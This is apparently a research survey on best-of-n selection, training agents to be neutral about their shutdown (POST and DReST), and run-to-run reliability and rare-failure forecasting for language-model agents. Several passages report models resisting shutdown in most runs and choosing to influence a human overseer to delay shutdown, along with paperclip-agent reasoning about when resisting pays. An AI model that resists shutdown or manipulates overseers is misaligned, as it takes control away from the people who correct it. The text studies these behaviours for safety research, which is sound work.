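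Huang and colleagues consider the answers' true quality instead. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the language model's ordinary answers. Because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε. Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but it also raises the possible damage from the reward model's errors.

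How well this trade-off works depends on coverage, which describes how much more likely the original model's good answers would have to become to match a better policy. If no answer needs more than a modest increase in probability and the developer chooses n well, best-of-n guarantees a shortfall in quality roughly proportional to ε, which is close to the best guarantee any method can give. If only the average increase is modest, the shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee is proportional to ε^(2/3) at best. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

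For the harder case, Huang and colleagues propose a randomised rule that multiplies each answer's original probability by

max{0, (r(y) − τ)/β}

where the threshold τ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty, and cannot exceed roughly the maximum score divided by β. To apply the rule, the software goes through the draws in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Extra draws make this procedure more exact without pushing it towards more extreme answers, so quality has a guaranteed floor however many draws are available.

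They tested the rule on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 draws. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. Both methods raised accuracy by 12–13% with the two largest reward models, and there was no clear difference between them. The comparison gave the new rule an advantage because the researchers tuned β but not n. They expected best-of-n to do well on tasks like these, where answers are either right or wrong and the two kinds of coverage coincide.

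### Testing for harmful selection

Developers can check for harmful selection before they choose n. Gui and colleagues compare the average quality of the top-scoring answers with that of all answers. If the top group is worse, a large n is dangerous. The test needs some answers of known quality. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result.

The evaluation covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in code generation. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. For three others, every increase in the number of draws made the programs worse, with total losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

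The test predicted well where a limit on n would help. So did an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranks answers correctly, and the difference in how well they predicted was not statistically significant. Neither can rule out problems at values of n larger than those in the data, because a fault confined to the top 0.01% of answers affects at most 0.3% of selections with 32 draws but can affect 63% with 10,000.

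### Does the randomness itself help?

Gui and colleagues also compared two remedies, a fixed limit on n and a form of soft best-of-n. They chose the limit on half the data and tested it on the other half. In the six problem cases, the limit raised accuracy by 9.24 percentage points over best-of-32, and soft selection by 9.16. Adding chance to the final choice brought no clear benefit over taking fewer draws. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their method always picks the answer with the highest corrected score.

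In these experiments, the benefit seems to come from staying close to familiar answers. Even in the toy example, developers who know how quality depends on the score can avoid the decline with a deterministic rule that returns the draw with the highest expected quality instead of the highest score.

All these methods still begin with random draws, which limit each answer's probability. Any rule that returns one of n independent draws keeps that limit, whether its final choice is random or fixed. A system that always gave the single most familiar answer would lose it, and any hidden fault in that answer would appear every time. Familiarity makes such a fault less likely, but random draws limit how often an unnoticed fault can appear. The draws can come from a seeded generator, as long as the seed is unrelated to which answers are harmful.

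## Training agents to be random about when they are shut down

Whatever an agent's goal is, it can usually achieve more by staying switched on, so it may have a reason to resist being switched off. The shutdown problem is to design agents that pursue goals competently but do nothing to prevent or cause their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Other researchers later tested three leading models and found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance.

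One possible solution is an agent that values stopping and carrying on exactly equally, but Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent would start to prefer carrying on if the work ahead became slightly more valuable. He proposes training agents to choose at random how long they run, and to keep doing so however good or bad the alternatives become.

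### Random choice as a lack of preference

A trajectory is one possible run of an agent, from start to shutdown. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST therefore picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length. In earlier sections, random choice helped an agent to hedge or to escape from a loop, but here it shows that the agent has no preference between lengths.

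This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference, where a small improvement to one option breaks the tie. Thornley compares it to a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still chooses at random when the mint has chocolate chips, although she always takes mint with chips over plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete because no single scale of value can represent them. A large enough improvement to the mint would probably make her choose it every time, but no improvement should make a POST agent prefer one length to another.

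A known weakness of incomplete preferences is that they can allow a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. The customer might swap her mint with chips for pistachio, and then the pistachio for plain mint, which she likes less than mint with chips. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

POST is meant to work even if training gives the agent the wrong goal. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips could still be neutral about when it shuts down. Developers can also observe the length of a trajectory directly, while deciding whether an agent has manipulated someone takes more complicated judgement. Thornley therefore expects POST to be easier to train than full agreement with human wishes, but nobody has yet compared the two experimentally.

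### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of rounds in what looks to it like the same environment. In each round it can collect coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value c, its reward in round i is

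λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The terms work as follows:

- c/m is the coin's value as a fraction of m, the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. Taking everything available earns 1 at any length, so longer trajectories have no built-in advantage.
- a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length.
- k is the number of lengths available, so (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had used them all equally.
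- λ is a number between 0 and 1. It shrinks the reward for a length that the agent has used more than its even share, and raises the reward for one it has neglected.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent always takes the best coin available. In the first round the exponent is 0, so the agent earns 1. In the second, repeating the first length gives an exponent of 1 − 1/2, which multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. Switching gives an exponent of 0 − 1/2, which multiplies the reward by about 1.05. The incentive to switch grows as the agent keeps choosing the same length. After 31 rounds at one length, choosing it again would multiply the reward by about 0.20, and switching would multiply it by about 5.1.

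| Policy over two rounds | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Same length both times | 1.949 |
| Fair coin in each round | 2.001 |
| Switch in the second round | 2.054 |

The best policy in the table is deterministic, but it requires the agent to know what it did in the first round. Developers therefore hide earlier rounds from the agent. Like other memoryless agents that cannot tell their situations apart, it then does best by randomising. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability p each time, its choices in any two rounds match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one round, a policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

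In a complicated task, developers may not know m. To see how much this matters, the researchers left m out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With λ = 0.9, the agents still chose fairly randomly when the first coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10. A lower λ would widen this range.

### Two measures and a series of grids

The experiments use two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

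−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. A 79–21 split scores about 0.74.

Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only the coins it could reach at the length it chose. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 without pressing the button and 4 after pressing it. An agent that always presses the button and takes the 4 has a usefulness of 1. So does an agent that presses it half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach, although it collects only 3 on average.

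Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents separately in each of nine small grids. In their main example, shutdown comes after four moves, or eight if the agent presses the button. Ten agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Ten ordinary agents, rewarded only for the value of their coins, averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, although they also had to learn to vary how long they ran before shutdown.

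The agents described above never faced an unfamiliar grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others based on new designs. They also trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The scores below are from the tests.

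| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, DReST | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In one set of 1,000 test answers, the ordinary Llama model always pressed the button and took the higher coin. The DReST model did this in 436 answers. In the other 564, it took the best coin without pressing the button.

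The researchers were surprised that the DReST networks were more useful. With PPO, the ordinary agents had done better than the DReST agents on the training grids (0.95 against 0.89) but did worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. If so, other ways of adding noise during training might help in the same way.

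### From choosing a length to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent trained to choose at random between fixed shutdown times will not sacrifice anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. This is his response to the concern that an agent that presses a delay button half the time looks unsafe. In the real world, he says, a capable agent never gets to choose exactly when it shuts down. It might shut down early or late whatever it does, and its actions only change the probabilities.

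In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and its only benefit is to make late shutdown more likely. An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown gains nothing by resisting, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. It differs from the neutrality score, which measures only how evenly an agent picks between fixed lengths.

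POST alone does not imply this result. Thornley's proof also needs the following conditions:

- The lack of preference must extend from trajectories to gambles over trajectories. He derives this from POST and three further conditions, one of which is that the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- If the agent has no preference between several outcomes, it must not pay to make some of them more likely. A customer who is happy to let a spinning wheel pick her ice cream has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
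- The agent must never choose an option when it prefers another that is available.
- Resisting must have a cost. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at one or more.

Thornley expects competent agents to meet the first three conditions. The last depends on the situation, and he argues that it nearly always holds because resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power. It can fail by accident, as when an agent builds a factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Installing several buttons would make this less likely. The condition also fails if resisting uses no resources, but developers can try to give the agent a reason not to resist, for example by training it to dislike resisting, even if that training only partly works.

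The argument is also inconclusive when resisting shutdown is worse at one run length but better at another. For these cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's value at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent would take surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expects 10 paperclips if it resists and runs for longer. If paperclips count equally in the short and long runs, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

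Thornley replies that the agent would resist only weakly. Surviving after a token effort would be even stronger evidence that the agent is powerful, so it might expect 11 paperclips in that case. In his example, the token effort raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects such cases to become rarer as agents learn how powerful they are. Both replies depend on predictions about how future agents will reason, which cannot be tested with experiments in small grids.

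### Tests of paying to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues gave their language model 100 choices in which it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In one, leaving the overseer alone gave a 90% chance of 21 coins and a 10% chance of 46, or 23.5 on average. Influencing the overseer gave a 25% chance of 8 coins and a 75% chance of 30, or 24.5 on average. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time.

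The theory predicts a rate of zero. A model that had only learned to pick randomly between any two options would score about 50%, so this test cannot show that the DReST model had become unwilling to pay.

A June 2026 version of the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, provides better evidence. The researchers trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo, where the model could finish on time or request a longer run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts in which a model could give up some quality to make a late shutdown more likely. In one example, doing so raised the expected score for a speech from 6 to 6.5, but lowered the score by a point regardless of when shutdown came.

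| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 23% | 0% |

Random choice alone would have moved both models towards 50%, but both ended well below it. The training prompts had offered only outcomes that were certain, so the models applied something they learned in training to a new kind of choice.

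Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended not to, so its low rate in the main test may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid interfering with shutdown. That tendency might be welcome in practice, but it is not evidence for Thornley's argument. When influencing shutdown carried no penalty, Qwen was close to indifferent, and the argument gives no protection in that case.

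The results also depend on how the software turns probabilities into answers. If the DReST version of Qwen sampled its answers at temperature 1, it would influence shutdown on about 30% of these prompts. With greedy decoding it would do so on only 0.6% of them, but it would always choose the same length for a given prompt. By the behavioural definition, it would have a preference between lengths, even though its parameters had not changed.

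### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents ignore a real benefit of running for longer. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he keeps his money. The tax dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does its best for each possible run length but gives no weight to how much more it could do in a longer run.

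The usefulness score does not measure how many coins an agent gives up by choosing randomly between trajectory lengths, and this loss can grow without limit. If the short trajectory offers 2 coins and the long one 1,000, an agent that picks each with equal probability earns 501 on average, which is 499 fewer than if it always picked the long one. If the long trajectory offers a million coins, the agent gives up nearly half a million. With two equally likely lengths, the loss is at most half of what the agent could have earned, but with ten it can approach nine tenths.

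Thorstad also doubts that the benefits of this training justify its drawbacks. He argues that an agent with some concern for human wishes would treat an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. In his view, people who expect agents to resist shutdown catastrophically rely on assumptions they have not yet defended.

Thornley had addressed a similar comparison in 2025, using an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which someone demands $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, but you should still pay because you want an intact windscreen and paying makes that more likely. The agent doesn't prefer a longer run in this way, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the 1,000 coins.

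His other answer is that neutral agents can still plan ahead. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. Under Neutrality+, the first scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to measure. They left total coins out of the score because an agent that maximised them would prefer longer trajectories and might therefore resist shutdown.

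The loss remains when an agent has to pay for its own running time. Suppose it is doing a job worth $100 on a rented server and has a 10% chance of finishing before the lease runs out. Paying $1 to extend the lease would raise that chance to 90% and the expected profit from $10 to $89. But the extension costs $1 whether or not the agent finishes, so a neutral agent lets the lease expire. The operator can avoid this by deciding on extensions itself, which also keeps humans in control of how long the agent runs.

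### Is a coin flip evidence of safety?

Thornley and colleagues argue that training agents never to press the delay button would teach them to prefer short trajectories, and that a capable agent might then give up other things it values to bring its shutdown forward, for instance by behaving badly on purpose.

If an agent presses the button half the time, that is some evidence that training has removed a fixed preference for running longer. High usefulness means that the agent still picks the best coin at each trajectory length, which helps to rule out that it is choosing everything at random. Testers can rule out ordinary indifference by making the longer trajectory much more valuable and checking that the agent still chooses between the lengths at random.

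But none of this shows how the agent will behave when a person asks it to stop. The button tests contain no such request, and an agent that ignored half of all real requests would be dangerous. The agent might also have learned to randomise only when it meets a familiar-looking puzzle about coins or deadlines. The argument that the agent will allow shutdown also depends on it seeing real choices as uncertain. If a deployed model saw a situation as a straight choice between stopping now and carrying on, its training would favour carrying on half the time.

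Tests in which the agent must give something up to resist shutdown are more informative, because the theory predicts that it will never resist in them. Resisting 50% of the time in these tests counts against the agent, and so does Qwen's 30%, although that is a large improvement on 62%. Developers would also need to test the agent with direct requests to stop, opportunities to resist without giving anything up, and longer tasks in which it has to discover for itself how its actions affect its shutdown.

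## Rare failures over many runs and many copies

Developers may test a few copies of an agent and then run thousands. Suppose 1,000 copies all face the same input, such as a misleading web page. If the agent is deterministic and fails on 0.1% of inputs, either every copy fails or none does. If each copy instead fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, one copy fails on average.

| | Deterministic copies | Independent copies |
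|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 0.1% | 63% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 0.1% | Practically zero (10⁻³⁰⁰⁰) |

The 63% comes from the formula for repeated draws, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Fixed behaviour is much better if a single failure is a disaster, as when every copy holds the same password and one leak is enough to expose it. If only mass failure is a disaster, independent variation is better. For example, a power company can cope when one of its 1,000 substation controllers trips by mistake, but not when they all do. If each failure adds the same amount of harm, the two are equally good on average.

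Deterministic copies also have a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 unrelated inputs, and when they do, all 1,000 copies fail together. They differ from randomised copies in this way only if the copies share each input. If each copy receives a different, unrelated input, deterministic copies fail separately too.

Copies of a model may not fail independently, even if their answers are sampled at random. They share the same parameters, so an input that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. Suppose one input in 500 gives every copy a 50% chance of failing, and all other inputs are safe. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but on the bad input about half the copies fail at once. To predict how the copies will fail, developers therefore need to know how much a model varies on the same input and how much its chance of failure differs between inputs.

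### What temperature does to a rare failure

To apply a temperature T, the software divides each possible token's score zᵢ by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T therefore takes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1 and raises it to the power 1/T. Suppose a model must choose between a token that keeps a file and one that deletes it, and the odds at temperature 1 are 999 to 1 in favour of keeping it. At temperature 0.5, the odds are about a million to 1. Under greedy decoding, the model never deletes the file.

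Lowering the temperature makes failures more frequent when the harmful token is the more likely one. If the model deletes the file 60% of the time at temperature 1, it does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. A lower temperature pushes the probability of each choice towards 0 or 1, so copies of the model become more likely to fail together than separately.

Users can't always choose the sampling settings. According to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept only the defaults.

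### How often models change their behaviour

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the 20 answers, the label varied for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The next table shows how often it varied among the five answers at a single temperature.

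| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Hardware effects cause some of the changes under greedy decoding, and the judge causes others, including at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 changes.

Raising the temperature made the models less consistent but did not make them comply more often overall. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suggests that some answers at that setting may have been incoherent. Answers were least consistent when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. In a closer study of Llama-3.1-8B, a request was classed as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 89% of copyright-related requests and none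 of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Agents vary in what they do as well as what they say. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times at temperature 1 on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same call, so any variation came from the models. The sequences of tools that the agents used had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the details they entered into the tools had an average similarity of 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

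Only some of this variation mattered. When a model used nearly the same sequence of tools every time, it was correct in 90% of runs, compared with 61% when the sequence varied more. Differences in the details had no clear relationship with success, since many were different ways of writing the same thing.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed medical orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. At temperature 0.05, the orders still differed in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any. In 22 of the 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its scores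 did not reflect these differences. Bellibatlu and colleagues present the results as proof that such variation exists, and do not expect the same rates in other models.

Three recent studies repeated tasks with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 coding tasks selected for difficulty, *Unsatz* (2026) used 20 problems in scientific discovery, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) used 50 everyday tasks on a computer. The table shows how many tasks each model fully solved.

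| Tasks and runs | Model | Every run | Some runs | No run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coding tasks, five runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 38 | 53 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| 20 discovery problems, three runs | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 computer tasks, five runs | GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 2 | 6 |

On the computer tasks, whether GPT-6 Astra succeeded depended almost entirely on the task. If a thousand copies were given one of the six unsolved tasks, nearly all would probably fail, even though each copy samples its own answers. The coding results also depended on the task, but less strongly. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 79 tasks at least once and probably none in all five runs. It actually solved 47 at least once and 9 in all five,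 because its successes and failures clustered by task.

### Success on every attempt

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts two ways that benchmarks summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund all day.

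If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time and ten times in a row 35% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that raising the single-run success rate to the power k gives the chance of k successes in a row only if the runs are independent. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^k (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed) is 90% for every k. Its failures are also easier to avoid, because anyone who knows which tasks it fails can give those tasks to someone else.

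The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Opus 5.5 solved more of the coding tasks at least once in five attempts, but GPT-6 Astra solved more of them on all five. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can check several attempts, while Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right.

It is less clear whether stronger models are generally more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task and the temperature at zero wherever they could set it. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its consistency on that task is

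(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Average consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of faults and found that a stronger model mainly made them more consistent. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

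Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it should be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately.

Developers also need many runs to tell whether a change has improved an agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 coding tasks in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set. Detecting a one-point gain took about 36, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

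### The case against deterministic inference

Some engineers want language models to give exactly the same output whenever they receive the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) argues against making this the normal way to run or test them. According to the paper, a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single greedy answer reveals very little of that distribution, which hides both abilities and dangers.

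Their reasoning experiment used two sets of mathematics questions and one set of general knowledge questions. They compared one greedy answer with 16 sampled answers, and counted a question as solved if any of the 16 was right. Accuracy rose from 67% to 82% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 62% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64% to 72% for Mixtral-8×7B. They use the term "collapsed failures" for questions where the greedy answer is wrong but some samples are right, because the model can reach the right answer but greedy decoding doesn't produce it.

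The safety experiment used collections of harmful requests and sampled eight answers to each. A request counted as a failure if any of its eight answers was harmful. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | Harmful answer in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

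The models that looked safest under greedy decoding had the largest share of hidden risk. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 89% of the requests that counted as failures had a harmless greedy answer. But the captions describe both sets of results as simulated, while the text presents them as measurements. They are therefore weaker evidence than the measurements by Angell and colleagues, who also found that repeated sampling exposed far more harmful answers than greedy decoding.

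Joshi and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

- draw 4, 8 or 16 answers per question and report how the score changes with the number of answers
- include reworded questions, and state which sampling settings they used
- look for rare harmful answers in safety tests, and keep checking with repeated samples after deployment.

They would keep deterministic inference for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, reconstructing past behaviour and some kinds of training.

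### Testing the system that people will use

Sampling many answers in testing reveals failures that a greedy test misses, but sampling in deployment also causes those failures. Suppose a model's greedy answer to a certain request is safe, but 5% of its sampled answers are harmful. A greedy test finds nothing wrong. If the operators also deploy the model with greedy decoding, people who make that exact request get the safe answer, apart from small hardware effects. If the operators deploy it with sampling, about one in 20 of those people gets a harmful answer. The test misleads the operators only in the second case, because the deployed model uses a different decoding method from the one they tested.

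The simulated safety results also compare one greedy answer with eight sampled ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 28% chance of at least one harmful answer in eight is compatible with an average risk as low as 4% per answer, close to the 3% for a greedy answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average could be as low as 4.7%, below the 6% for a greedy answer. The results show that more attempts bring more harm, as they would for any model with some chance of a harmful answer, but not that a single sampled answer is more dangerous than a greedy one.

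Sixteen attempts at a reasoning problem help only if someone can recognise the right answer among them. A programmer can often do this by running tests, but an agent that has sent an email cannot take it back and try again.

A majority vote avoids the need to recognise the right answer. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared a greedy answer with the most common of ten sampled answers. On reworded questions, Claude kept 85–91% of its original accuracy with the vote and 79–82% with the greedy answer. A vote usually varies less between runs than a single sampled answer, so this benefit comes from averaging out the randomness.

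Many-sample tests are still useful for a system that will run greedily, because they can show that it is close to choosing a harmful action. Suppose a model has to choose between two actions and gives the harmful one a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding never selects it, but a slightly different wording might raise its probability above 50%, and then every copy given that wording would select it every time. A single greedy test would give the same result for the original wording if the harmful action's probability were one in a million.

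Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare agent tests to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the software. They call for tools that check how an agent's behaviour is distributed over many runs, for example by checking that it asks for confirmation in at least 99 runs out of 100.

The number of runs evaluators need depends on what they want to know. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict for a request 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends one answer for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is enough to learn how a model usually responds, but a majority verdict leaves out rare failures, so a model that refuses 19 times and complies once counts as refusing.

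Finding rare failures takes many runs. If a failure has a probability of 0.1% per run, evaluators need about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they see no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by estimating how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses these estimates to predict what will happen over many more queries:

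1. Take a set of test queries that resemble those the deployed model will receive.
2. Estimate the probability p that each query produces the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
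5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, to estimate the highest probability among n queries.

The method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If failure probabilities are written as powers of ten, and the size of the exponent is plotted against the number of queries with both axes logarithmic, the tail of many distributions is close to a straight line. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it would shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then fail about one time in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test that drew one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably have shown no failures.

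The researchers tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the test queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

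A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude). The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. When they extrapolated from 1,000 queries to 500,000, the average error was about twentyfold, compared with about three-hundredfold for the simpler method.

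Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%.

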